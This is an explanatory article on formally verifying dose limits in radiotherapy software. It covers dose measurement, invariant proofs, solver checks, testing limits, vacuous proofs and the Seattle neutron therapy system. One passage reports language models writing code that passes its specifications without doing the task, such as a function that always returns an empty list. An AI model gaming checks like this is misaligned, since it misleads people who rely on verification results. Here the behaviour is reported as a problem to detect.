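# Formal Verification of Dose Limits and Other Narrow Safety Properties in Safety-Critical Software

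## What does it mean to prove a radiotherapy machine's software safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automated reasoning to show that a system satisfies a stated property in every case its model allows. Engineers mostly reserve it for software whose errors can kill people or cost a lot of money, such as flight controls, operating-system kernels and radiotherapy machine software.

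Radiotherapy suits formal verification because its most obvious danger, too high a dose, can be measured. Physicists measure absorbed dose in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. A large enough dose in one session injures or kills, as happened in the accidents with the Therac-25 machine that Communications of the ACM's *Hacker-Proof Coding* recounts. A dose cap is a fixed upper limit on the dose delivered in one session. The value of a proof about such a cap depends on how the machine works and which parts of it are software.

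### How the machine makes, counts and stops a dose

Most hospitals treat deep tumours with a linear accelerator. It speeds electrons down a tube and, for X-ray treatment, drives them into a metal target that gives off X-rays. Metal leaves then shape the beam to the outline of the tumour. Other machines use other particles, but they too must turn the beam on, measure its output, and turn it off in time.

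The counting happens in an ionisation chamber, a thin gas-filled space between charged plates that sits in the path of the beam. Radiation knocks electrons off the gas atoms, and the plates collect the charge. According to the National School of Healthcare Science's *Critically evaluate function of ionisation chamber* (2019), ionisation is proportional to the mass of gas in the chamber, so a chamber open to the air needs a correction for temperature and pressure. It also needs a correction for ions that recombine before they reach a plate. A Varian Clinac, one make of accelerator, has two independent chambers, each with two pairs of plates.

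The chamber's electronics turn the charge into counts known as monitor units. State of Rhode Island's *Therapeutic Radiation Machines* defines the unit as a response of the beam monitoring system from which one can calculate the absorbed dose. The dose has to be calculated because the chamber sits in the head of the machine and never touches the patient. A physicist has to establish the conversion with a separate reference chamber connected to a charge meter, whose calibration the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, traces to primary standards. If 100 monitor units correspond to 1 Gy under reference conditions, a cap of 3 Gy becomes a cap of 300 counts, and the software uses the cap only in that form.

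The international safety standard for these accelerators is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60601-2-1. The fourth edition, IEC (2020), sets limits beyond which an interlock must prevent, interrupt or terminate irradiation. An interlock is a mechanism that cuts the beam, or keeps it off, when a required condition fails. This edition replaced the 2009 edition and its 2014 amendment. It was still current in May 2026, but IEC lists 2026 as its stability date, when the responsible committee reconfirms, amends, replaces or withdraws it.

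A single dose counter would be a single point of failure, so American state rules require safeguards. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 32* requires accelerators made after October 1993 to have a primary and a secondary monitoring system, each able to stop irradiation independently. The rule published by the Iowa Legislature (2026), which cites the IEC standard for its limits on stray radiation, requires newer machines to have at least two independently powered dose meters, or shared parts whose failure stops the beam.

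Software does only some of this work. *A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (Jacky, Risler and colleagues, 2001) describes how a neutron therapy machine in Seattle divides it between software and hardware. The software stores the prescriptions, compares the machine's actual settings with the prescribed ones, and sets interlocks when they disagree. The beam-on and beam-off buttons are hard-wired. To start a treatment, the main control computer loads the prescribed dose into a smaller computer, the dose monitor controller, and commands it to close its relays, the electrically operated switches that let the beam run. The controller then runs on its own and opens the relays when the count reaches the prescribed dose or when it detects an error. If any computer crashes, non-programmable mechanisms turn the beam off.

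This division also determines how much a proof has to cover. The trusted base of a property is the set of parts that must work correctly for the property to hold. For a fixed cap built into the dose controller, that base could be as small as the chamber, the controller and the relays. The claim that the patient receives the *prescribed* dose also depends on the main computer and the file it read the prescription from.

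### One sentence taken apart

"The delivered dose never exceeds the cap" is a property, a precise statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false of each run. To make it precise, engineers define "delivered dose" as a variable, such as the number of monitor units delivered since the session began, and "the cap" as a constant, such as 300. "Never" means at every step of every run, so a single step at 301 makes the property false. The specification is the full set of properties and assumptions against which engineers check the system. It would also include, for instance, the property that the beam stays off until the therapist presses the button.

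An environment assumption is a statement about sensors, hardware, people or surroundings that the proof takes as given. Proving the cap requires several. A monitor unit must correspond to no more than a known dose, the chamber must register all the radiation that passes, and the relay must open within a known time. The beam must also stay below a known intensity while the relay is opening, because this limits the dose that can arrive during the delay. This is one reason the IEC standard covers only machines with a maximum dose rate between 0.001 and 1 Gy per second. At 1 Gy per second, a relay that takes a twentieth of a second to open lets through another 0.05 Gy after the command to stop. If the specification leaves no margin for that amount, the real machine can exceed the cap even if its program is correct.

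Now suppose the program reads a count of 299, finds it below 300 and allows one more pulse, which adds two units. The count ends at 301. A concrete state or run like this one, in which a checking tool finds that the property fails, is called a counterexample, and an engineer can follow it step by step to locate the problem.

Jacky's *Formal Safety Analysis of the Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* defines safety using two sets of states, where a state is a snapshot of all the variables at one moment. One set holds the states that the program can reach, and the other holds the states that the specification counts as safe. The program is safe if every reachable state is also a safe one. Somebody has to describe the safe states separately, because nobody can infer them from the code, which determines only what the machine will do. To prove safety without listing all the possible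 runs, it is enough to show that the initial state is safe and that each kind of step, taken from any safe state, ends in a safe state. A statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant.

The cap is what computer scientists call a "safety property", a requirement that something bad never happens. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "safety". A "liveness property" is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the beam turning off or the patient receiving the whole prescribed dose. A finite run of the software can show that the cap has been violated, but it can't show that a liveness property has, because the good event might still come at the next step. A counterexample to a liveness property has to be a run that goes on forever without the good event, typically a loop.

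Both kinds of requirement matter, because a machine that never switches on also satisfies the dose cap. A proof that holds only because the system never does anything relevant is vacuous, as is a proof from contradictory assumptions. Jacky therefore checked parts of the Seattle design in a notation that includes "until" and "eventually". But "eventually" alone does little to protect a patient, since it sets no limit on how long the beam can stay on. Once engineers add a deadline, such as "within 50 milliseconds", the requirement is again that something bad never happens, namely the beam staying on past the deadline.

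### How tools and people find the proofs

In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified version of the program, and a tool constructs every state that this version can reach, under every possible ordering of concurrent tasks. If the property fails on any path, the tool prints the entire failing run. But a hundred on/off variables already allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, so the simplified version usually leaves out much of the real program, and someone has to judge whether the omissions matter. A common compromise is bounded model checking, which covers every run up to a fixed length. Zachary Tatlock, a computer scientist who worked with the Seattle engineers, told Communications of the ACM that checking every run up to 100 steps does not rule out a failure at step 101.

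Solver-based checking can work on the code itself. A tool translates part of the program into logical and arithmetic constraints, adds the negation of the property, and passes everything to a solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy all the constraints together. For the cap, the solver looks for a count of at most 300 and a pulse, allowed by the program, that together exceed 300. Any such pair, like 299 and 2 in the example above, is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that no such pair exists, the step is safe for all values. The search is automatic, but programmers often have to supply loop invariants, and the solver can fail on hard arithmetic.

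With an interactive proof assistant, a person writes the proof and the assistant checks that each step follows logically. This method can prove the widest range of properties, because a human can supply an idea that automatic search would miss. It was used to verify CompCert, a C compiler whose proof covers any program it might compile. Tatlock identified the labor involved as the obstacle, because an expert had to write a proof for every version of the system, and a small change in the code could invalidate a fact that the rest of the proof relied on. The Seattle group therefore used proof assistants only for the most critical components and lighter tools elsewhere.

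### Why testing runs out of time

Testing catches faults that a proof about a program cannot, such as a miswired relay, but testing for very rare failures takes more time than anyone has. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take. Software does not wear out, and in their view it is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs arrive at random, so its failures do too, and one can work out how long a test must run to measure their rate.

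The two NASA researchers took as their target a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, over a ten-hour mission. The number comes from aviation. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, explains it with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ hours in all. If ten systems on board have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and nobody expects any of the hundred to occur in the life of the fleet, then each condition gets a budget of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. (Butler and Finelli spread the same probability over ten hours, so their example is ten times stricter.)

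If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the probability P of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/μ), and therefore μ = −t / ln(1 − P),

where μ is the mean time to failure. With t = 10 and P = 10⁻⁹, μ comes to about 10¹⁰ hours. A test that runs n copies of the system until r failures have occurred lasts μr/n hours on average. With one copy and one failure that is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Ten thousand copies bring it down to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies, which means some 114,000 years. Even these figures are flattering, since a single observed failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate.

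Butler and Finelli also examined the usual shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as bugs are fixed. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A controller that takes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and on the fitted trend the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions and take a vote among their outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

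The paper points out that a system needs much less testing time if it receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years fall to 1.32 years. A therapy machine probably has functions of both sorts. It needs to check a prescription only once per treatment field, but the loop that reads the chamber and determines whether the beam stays on must run continually, and the cap depends on that loop.

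The aviation target is also a human choice, and a looser target can be tested. By the same formula, testing ten copies for a little over a year could be expected to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per ten hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Testing can therefore support a moderate claim, but not a claim that a fast control loop will never, or almost never, fail.

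The failure of testing at these extreme levels does not imply that proof succeeds. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can show whether formal verification works better than the alternatives at such levels, and that the choice must rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". A proof establishes that the stated property cannot be violated if the assumptions hold, but it does not give a failure rate. The assumptions may still be false, and the model may not match the machine.

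### The cap and the patient's life

Every term in the dose cap refers to something that the machine stores or measures, so an engineer can take the record of any run and decide whether the count stayed below 300 without knowing who the patient was. The requirement "The machine does nothing life-threatening" also forbids something, but the engineer cannot tell from the same record whether a run met it. That depends on where the beam entered the body, what earlier treatment the tissue had received, and how the tumour responds. A session that delivers no radiation obeys any cap, but the patient may still die of the untreated cancer.

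Rushby defines a failure as a departure from the service required of a system, whereas safety concerns accidents, which engineers define by their consequences outside the system. An excessive dose is a hazard, a state of the machine that can lead to harm under some conditions outside it, and the patient's death is the harm itself. For the dose cap, people can write a yes-or-no test over the machine's own variables and then prove that every run passes it. Nobody has yet managed to write such a test for harm to a life, and that difference needs explaining.

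## How is a hard limit on dose stated and proved?

Suppose a clinic wants software that keeps the dose in every session at or below 2.20 Gy. A separate part of the machine normally ends treatment at 2.00 Gy, and the cap is there in case that part fails. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the proof short. The beam delivers at most 0.10 Gy per second, and a sensor measures the dose so far, always to within 2% of the true dose. The software takes a reading every 10 milliseconds and commands the beam off once the reading reaches a threshold, T. The beam stops within 50 milliseconds of that command. The engineer has to choose T and then prove that the true dose never exceeds 2.20 Gy.

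Real machines come fairly close to these numbers. *Evaluation of a Faraday cup‐style detector as a beam diagnostic system* (Lopez, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives the mean dose rate of conventional treatment as 0.01 to 0.1 Gy per second, so the example is at the top of the range. *Characterization of a Novel 3 Megavolt Linear Accelerator* describes a dose monitor whose readings were reproducible to within 2%, though its response deviated from linear by up to 3%. Stopping times vary more, as shown by measurements of respiratory gating, in which the machine pauses the beam whenever breathing moves the tumour out of position. A carbon-ion system in *Commissioning and robustness evaluation of external laser sensor for respiratory gating* took 40.4 milliseconds from the movement to the end of the beam.

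### Choosing the threshold

The most dangerous sensor is one that reads low. If it reads 2% low, a true dose of T/0.98 shows up as exactly T. Imagine that the software takes a reading just under this level and leaves the beam on. Ten milliseconds pass before the next reading, which triggers the off command, and the beam may run for another 50 milliseconds after that. The largest possible dose is therefore

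T/0.98 + 0.10 × 0.06.

With T = 2.15, this comes to 2.1939 + 0.006 = 2.1999 Gy, just under the cap. With T = 2.16, the first term alone is 2.2041 Gy, which already exceeds the cap. The sensor's error accounts for most of the margin between 2.15 and 2.20 Gy, and the delay for only 0.006 Gy.

This calculation is sound, but it relies on the engineer having picked the right worst case. Another order of events, such as a restart in the middle of a session, might lead to a higher dose. A proof by invariant covers every order of events.

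### Finding an invariant that survives every step

The cap itself, "the true dose is at most 2.20 Gy", doesn't work as the invariant, because it fails the step-by-step check even though it is true of every run. The check has to start from every state the statement allows, whether or not the machine can reach it. One such state has a true dose of 2.1995 Gy with the beam on, and ten milliseconds later the dose is 2.2005 Gy, which is over the cap. The machine can never be in that first state, since even a low-reading sensor would have shown 2.155 Gy and the software would already have commanded the beam off.

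*Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (2022) and related work call a step like this, from a state that satisfies the candidate to one that violates it, a counterexample to induction. The remedy is to prove something stronger than the desired property. According to *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), which deals with hardware designs, a property can serve as its own invariant in simple cases, but for complex properties an engineer or a tool often has to find a stronger statement that implies them.

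What the plain cap leaves out is the dose still on its way. Let d be the true dose in grays at the moment when the software has just dealt with a reading, and let k be the number of 10-millisecond intervals for which the beam can still run. While the beam is on, k is 6, for the one interval before the next reading and the five that may follow an off command. The off command reduces k to 5, and from there it counts down to 0. Each interval adds at most 0.001 Gy. The invariant is

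d + 0.001k ≤ 2.20.

In words, the dose already delivered plus everything that can still arrive before the machine is able to stop must fit under the cap. Since k is never negative, this implies that d is at most 2.20. The proof now has a starting case and five kinds of step:

- At the start, the beam is off and nothing has been delivered, so the sum is 0.
- When the therapist presses the button, the software takes a reading and lets the beam run only if the reading is below 2.15. The true dose is then below 2.1939. With k now 6, the sum is below 2.1999.
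- If the beam is on and the next reading is below 2.15, the same argument applies, and the sum is again below 2.1999.
- If the beam is on and the next reading is 2.15 or more, the dose has risen by at most 0.001 since the last reading. The off command lowers k from 6 to 5, which takes 0.001 away. The sum cannot have risen.
- While the beam is stopping, every interval adds at most 0.001 to the dose and takes 1 from k, so again the sum cannot rise.
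- While the beam is off, nothing changes.

The ordinary stop at 2.00 Gy needs no separate argument, because an early off command only lowers k. The moments between readings need none either, because dose never goes down, so if it is within the cap at the next reading, it was within the cap until then. The case for the button press also covers a restart in mid-session, which the worst-case calculation might have missed. A real control program has many more kinds of step (105 in Jacky's description of the Seattle machine), but the proof follows the same pattern, and a longer treatment does not require a longer proof.

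### What the solver looks for

An engineer would normally hand these steps to a solver. To check the two steps that start with the beam on, a tool asks the solver for numbers that satisfy all of the following together, where r is the reading and a prime marks a value after the step:

- d + 0.006 ≤ 2.20 (the invariant holds before the step, with k = 6);
- d ≤ d′ ≤ d + 0.001 (the beam runs for ten milliseconds);
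- 0.98d′ ≤ r′ ≤ 1.02d′ (the sensor is within 2%);
- k′ = 6 if r′ < 2.15, and k′ = 5 otherwise (the program's decision);
- d′ + 0.001k′ > 2.20 (the invariant fails after the step).

Only the fourth line comes from the program. If k′ is 6, the last line requires a dose above 2.194, but a reading below 2.15 means a dose below 2.1939. If k′ is 5, the last line requires a dose above 2.195, but the first two lines limit the dose to at most 2.195. No values satisfy every line, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the tool reports that the steps are safe.

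If the engineer had chosen a threshold of 2.16, the solver would have found numbers that fit, such as a dose that rises from 2.194 to 2.195 while the sensor shows 2.152. The beam stays on, k′ is 6, and the sum is 2.201. An engineer can see from these figures that the sensor is reading low and that the threshold doesn't allow enough for this.

A check can fail because of a bug in the program or in the invariant. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes verification as a loop in which the user tries to prove that every step preserves the invariant, fails, repairs the program, the invariant, or both, and tries again. The state that the solver returns helps the user diagnose the failure. If the machine could reach that state, the program has a bug; otherwise, the invariant is too weak.

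The constraints above are easy for a solver because each term is a variable multiplied by a fixed number. Statements that nest "for every" and "there is" are much harder. The same paper reports that solvers fail to finish or return "unknown" for many of these statements, so the engineer gets neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### A bug that the proof finds

Now suppose the programmer stores the reading in an 8-bit counter, in units of 0.005 Gy. The threshold of 2.15 Gy becomes 430 units, and the program commands the beam off when the count is 430 or more. But the counter can hold only 0 to 255, and when one more unit arrives at 255, it goes back to 0. The count can never reach 430, so the program never commands the beam off.

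With an accurate sensor and the beam at full rate, the counterexample runs as follows.

| Time since beam on | True dose | Counter | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.75 s | 1.275 Gy | 255 | on |
| 12.80 s | 1.280 Gy | 0 | on |
| 21.50 s | 2.150 Gy | 174 | on, though the count should be 430 |
| 22.01 s | 2.201 Gy | 184 | on, and the cap is broken |

The ordinary stop at 2.00 Gy does not act in this run. The cap exists for the case where the ordinary stop fails, so the model is designed to allow that stop either to act or not. If the ordinary stop used the same counter, it would never act, because it would be waiting for a count of 400.

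Any test that stops short of 1.28 Gy would show only correct readings. Bounded model checking with one step per reading would need 2,201 steps to reach the violation. The solver needs only one, because it can start from a dose of 2.194 Gy with the counter at 182. The step raises the dose to 2.195 Gy and the counter to 183. Since 183 is below 430, the beam stays on, and the solver reports that the invariant is broken.

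The solver finds this only if the tool treats the counter as an 8-bit number. If the engineer's model uses ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, the proof goes through and the bug stays in the machine. The same gap opens whenever people verify a design and then write the code separately. Jacky notes that the formal analysis of the Seattle program covered the specification and could not reveal coding errors, which his group looked for with inspections and tests. (A one-byte variable that rolled over to zero played a part in one of the Therac-25 accidents.)

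Using a 16-bit counter fixes the program, and the invariant helps prove that 16 bits are enough. If the true dose is at most 2.20 Gy, the reading is at most 2.244 Gy, or 448 whole units, which is below the counter's maximum of 65,535.

### The same code on a different machine

The proof used four assumptions about the environment: the maximum dose rate, sensor accuracy, the interval between readings and the stopping time. The table shows how high the dose can get when some of these assumptions are false and the threshold stays at 2.15 Gy.

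| What changes | Largest dose the code allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1999 Gy |
| The beam takes 0.29 s to stop | 2.22 Gy |
| The sensor reads up to 5% low | 2.27 Gy |
| The dose rate is 100 times higher, at 10 Gy/s | 2.79 Gy |
| The dose rate is 10 Gy/s and the sensor registers only 80% of the dose | 3.29 Gy |

The stopping time of 0.29 seconds comes from *Measurement of the temporal latency of a respiratory gating system* (Stock, Chu and Fontenot, 2022), which measured how long a hospital accelerator took to pause after a signal at its gating input. The uncertainty was 0.25 seconds, nearly as large as the figure itself. This makes a specification hard to write, because a proof needs a maximum that the delay never exceeds, whereas measurements give an average and a spread. Guidelines can supply a number to design to. *Comprehensive beam delivery latency evaluation for gated proton therapy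 system* quotes a recommended delay of under 100 milliseconds for gated X-ray treatment. If the example's beam took 100 milliseconds to stop, a threshold of 2.145 Gy would be low enough, but somebody would still have to establish that the particular machine meets the guideline.

The rows with the higher dose rate are no mere thought experiment, because researchers are trying out much faster beams. FLASH radiotherapy delivers at least 40 Gy per second, in the hope of sparing healthy tissue while still controlling the tumour. At that rate, the example's 60 milliseconds of delay would add 2.4 Gy, more than the whole cap. The sensors also suffer. Ionisation chambers saturate when each pulse carries a very large dose, which means they register a smaller share of it, and the reading falls behind the truth just when accuracy matters most. (Saturated chambers also gave falsely low readings in a Therac-25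 accident.)

*Beam control system and output fine-tuning for safe and precise delivery* (Konradsson, Wahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team modified a hospital accelerator to run at more than 160 Gy per second. They switched off the signal from its built-in monitor chamber, because the high dose rate would have made the machine interrupt itself. They used a modified external chamber instead, correcting its reading for saturation after every pulse, and added a pulse counter and a timer that could each stop the beam independently. After these changes, a proof about the original dose-control software would no longer have applied to the machine.

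*Development and evaluation of an in vivo dose‐based monitoring system* (DeFrancisco, Richeson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the software's behavior from the hardware's unusually clearly. The team fitted a light-emitting dose sensor to a converted accelerator that delivered about 127 Gy per second, and programmed its controller to stop the beam after a set number of pulses. The controller sent its stop signal at the correct pulse in all 25 tests, so a proof that it counted correctly would have held in each of them. In eight of the tests, the machine still delivered one to three extra pulses because the circuits downstream took up to 11 milliseconds to respond. When the team set a dose instead of a number of pulses, the result differed from the requested dose by as much as 1.45 Gy on average.

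### A proof that holds because nothing happens

A program that never turns the beam on passes the solver's check vacuously, since the dose, k and their sum all stay at 0.

To rule out the program that never turns the beam on, the engineer adds a requirement that the machine can deliver the prescription. Once the therapist has pressed the button at the start of a session, the cap software must leave the beam on at least until the true dose reaches 2.00 Gy, unless something else stops it. The useful program passes because a sensor that reads 2% high shows 2.04 Gy at that dose, which is below the 2.15 Gy reading at which the cap acts. Even with that sensor error, the cap cannot act before the true dose reaches 2.15/1.02, or about 2.11 Gy.

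This requirement describes what the machine is able to do and does not guarantee that every patient gets 2.00 Gy. The specification's assumptions limit the dose rate only from above, so a beam that emits nothing meets them all. To prove that the machine eventually delivers the dose, the engineer would also have to assume a minimum dose rate.

The delivery requirement sets a minimum for the threshold T and the cap sets a maximum, so with a worse sensor no threshold satisfies both. If readings could be off by 5%, a true dose of 2.00 Gy might show as 2.10 Gy, so T would have to be above 2.10 Gy, but the cap would require T to be no higher than about 2.08 Gy. In this example, the largest sensor error that still allows a workable threshold is roughly 4.6%. The 2% and 3% deviations of the real dose monitor mentioned above would together exceed this if both could occur at their worst in the same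 session.

Large pulses cause a similar conflict. Konradsson and colleagues' machine delivered about 0.85 Gy per pulse, so two full pulses give 1.70 Gy and three give 2.55 Gy. Under a cap of 2.20 Gy, such a machine could not deliver 2.00 Gy using only full pulses. The group worked around this by firing the first pulse before the circuit that powers it had fully charged, which made that pulse smaller.

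Contradictory assumptions produce empty proofs that are harder to notice. Suppose that, besides the 2% limit, someone adds a note to the specification from an old calibration sheet, saying that the sensor always reads at least 0.05 Gy too high. For doses below 2.5 Gy, 0.05 Gy is more than 2% of the dose, so no reading can satisfy both assumptions. The solver then finds no counterexample to the cap because it can't find any step with a reading, and it would also pass the program with the 8-bit counter.

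One way to catch this is to replace the conclusion with an unrelated statement and rerun the proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that does this automatically for mathematical theorems, using an opaque statement as the replacement. If the old proof still works, it didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a pair of functions from optics, led to this check. A translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language had passed as faithful, and only a review of the proof showed that two of the theorem's assumptions could not both be true. For the dose cap, an engineer can run a similar check by using the solver to try to prove that the dose never exceeds 0. If the proof succeeds, either the beam never comes on or the assumptions conflict.

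Vacuous results are common enough to justify such checks. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) call a property vacuous when some part of it makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it. Their example is the rule that an acknowledgement follows every request, in a system where no request ever comes. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. In *Modelling, Checking and Implementing a Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, Jacky and Patrick guarded against vacuous results in part of the Seattle program by using their tool to confirm that each operation could occur.

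Language models have recently written programs that meet their specifications without doing the task, just as a beam that never turns on meets a dose limit. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a model that had to write a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required that a number be in the result exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the result. The model's function always returned an empty list. Both halves of the condition are then false for every number, so they agree and the proof checker accepts the function.

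In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another group's system, in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples on one set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted samples contained no statement about what the result should be. The verifier had still proved lesser facts about them, such as that the program terminates. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting acceptance as a single number, since the original system had never asked for such statements.

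Weak specifications may be a bigger problem than completely empty ones. *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny specifications and found that only four were trivial. Sixty were too weak, meaning they were true of the program but guaranteed less than the reference specification. A weak specification is harder to spot than an empty one because the proof does establish something. An example would be a dose cap of 22.0 Gy caused by a misplaced decimal point, which neither the delivery requirement nor the swapped-conclusion test would expose.

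### Which dose the cap limits

So far the cap has applied to a single session, so the software must detect when a session begins. If the computer crashes after 2.00 Gy and restarts with its counter at 0, the machine could deliver another 2.20 Gy to the same patient in the same session without the counter ever exceeding the cap. The count must therefore survive a restart, and the memory that stores it must be added to the trusted base.

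Capping the total dose for a course of treatment takes more information than capping each session. Thirty sessions of 2.00 Gy add up to 60 Gy, but a cap of 2.20 Gy per session would allow 66 Gy. To hold the total to a tighter limit, the software needs the patient's identity and the dose delivered in every earlier session, including any on other machines. An error in the hospital's records could then let the total exceed the cap even if the control program works correctly. DeFrancisco and colleagues cite rules in their own state that require a clinic to report a total dose that differs from the prescribed total by more than 20%, or a weekly dose that differs from the prescribed weekly dose by more than 30%. Software that enforced those limits would also need the correct prescription.

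The hardest limit is a cap on the dose at a particular point in the body, such as the spinal cord. The example's sensor reports one number for the whole beam, but the dose at a point depends on where the beam enters, how deep the point lies and what tissue is in the way. A detector on the patient helps only in part. DeFrancisco and colleagues needed two conversion factors for the same detector. One nanocoulomb of charge corresponded to 0.053 Gy at a depth of 1.2 centimetres when the detector lay on the surface, and to 0.037 Gy when it was at that depth. They also consider single-point detectors unsuitable as the main control of a beam, because such detectors sample so little of it. To state a cap for the spinal cord, an engineer would have to add variables for the cord's position and the tissue in front of it, and find assumptions about the patient's body that are as firm as the 2% and 50-millisecond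 figures.

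## What has been proved about working radiation systems?

The best-documented proof about a working radiotherapy machine is for the Clinical Neutron Therapy System at the University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle. It concerns the requirement that the beam turn off when one of the machine's settings, such as the angle from which the beam enters the patient, leaves its prescribed range. It does not establish a limit on the dose. The machine's engineers began working with formal specifications in the early 1990s, when no tool could check their main requirement.

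The machine's cyclotron, a circular accelerator, fires protons at a beryllium target to produce neutrons. Forty steel leaves shape the neutron beam. A gantry carries them around the patient so that the beam can enter from any angle, and the couch can slide in three directions and rotate in two. Doctors use neutrons against tumours that resist X-rays, and they prescribe smaller doses because a gray of neutrons does more damage than a gray of X-rays. A typical course is 16 sessions of 1.15 Gy, or 18.4 Gy in all, compared with 70 to 80 Gy for X-ray treatment (Lehnert, 2026, *Neutron Dosimetry and Intensity Modulated Neutron Therapy (IMNT)*). Engineers therefore have to choose a dose cap for the type of radiation. The 2.20 Gy cap in the earlier example would be nearly twice a normal session in Seattle.

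### A requirement beyond the checkers of the 1990s

Jacky and Risler, in *Formal Specifications for a Cyclotron Control System*, describe how they began to supplement a thorough prose specification of the control system with a mathematical one. The Seattle group used Z, a notation that combines logic, set theory and arithmetic in a form that tools can read. Jacky and Patrick used it to express the central requirement of the therapy program. They defined a treatment as safe when three conditions hold: the measured setup of the machine is physically safe, it matches the prescribed setup, and the prescribed setup is one of the stored prescriptions. The requirement is then a single line:

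BeamOn ⇒ SafeTreatment.

In words, whenever the beam is on, all three conditions hold.

Jacky and Patrick concluded that no checker available at the time could check this line. Nitpick could examine a single operation on structured data, but not on numbers. The model checker SMV could follow long sequences of operations, but only if each variable took a few simple values. Checking the Seattle requirement took both abilities, because the program reaches a treatment through many operations and each prescription is a large structure full of numbers.

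They therefore tried SMV on a small part of the design, the process that exchanges messages with the controller for the couch and gantry. This process had 13 kinds of step, described in 227 lines of Z. To make it small enough for SMV to check, they replaced each queue of commands with its length, and the contents of each message with a yes-or-no value for whether the message was valid. They had already found three errors in early versions of this design with pencil and paper, so they put the errors back one at a time to test whether SMV would detect them.

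The model checker found all three known errors in a fraction of a second. Each error could make the process stop forever, and the tool printed a run of at most 18 states leading to that failure. It found all three only because the engineers had asked whether a waiting process always runs again eventually. When they asked instead whether the process was always in one of its two permitted conditions, the tool exposed only one of the errors. It found nothing new in the corrected design. The trial showed that model checking could catch known faults in a simplified fragment, but it did not address the central requirement.

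The whole design had 410 variables and took 2,103 lines of Z to specify. Jacky reports that his group checked it by comparing each of the 105 kinds of step with the safety invariants, mostly by eye and with a few calculations on paper, which he calls "tedious and fallible". The programmers then wrote 15,786 lines of C from the specification, and they formally derived or verified no more than a few pages of that code.

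The program went into use in July 1999. By May 2001, according to Jacky and colleagues, it had delivered more than 9,000 treatment fields (single beams, each with its own settings) without delivering an incorrect treatment. Staff found ten errors during that time. In the most serious, the program kept a wrong count of a patient's treatments or a wrong figure for the dose so far. Therapists noticed on the first day that the figures disagreed. A cap on the total dose for a course of treatment would depend on these records being correct.

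It is hard to say how much the formal specification contributed to the good record. The program had less than one error per thousand lines when it went into use, compared with 2.1 in a treatment-planning program the same group had written earlier without formal methods. But the group had also automated much of its testing in the meantime, and the two programs did different jobs.

### The safety case of 2016

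In 2015 the hospital replaced the C program with one built on EPICS, a toolkit that physics laboratories use to control their instruments. Experienced EPICS developers had warned against relying on it for safety-critical operations. The Seattle staff used it anyway for tasks that relays and simple controllers could not perform, such as comparing dozens of settings with a prescription. They asked computer scientists at the university to help check the new program.

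A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most are long documents in ordinary language, which makes gaps and fallacies hard to spot. In *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) wrote a safety case for a radiotherapy machine so that a computer could check the logic and collect the evidence. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a real system.

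Their "prescription safety" property requires the beam to turn off during treatment if any physical machine setting moves outside the prescription's tolerances and the operator has not given the manual override command. The override exists because a faulty sensor can raise a false alarm during treatment. But if an operator overrides a true alarm by mistake, the beam can stay on with a wrong setting without violating the property.

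The argument has the form

S ⇒ P,

where P is prescription safety and S is a model of the whole machine, made up of one or more properties for each component. For the angle of the couch, for example, the chain runs as follows. A sensor measures the angle, and an embedded controller sends the reading to the therapy control program. The program compares it with the prescription. If the difference is too large, it signals a programmable logic controller, a simple industrial computer, to open relay 2754. Opening this relay cuts the power to coil 1623, which makes a hard-wired relay open, and the cyclotron loses the power that accelerates its particles.

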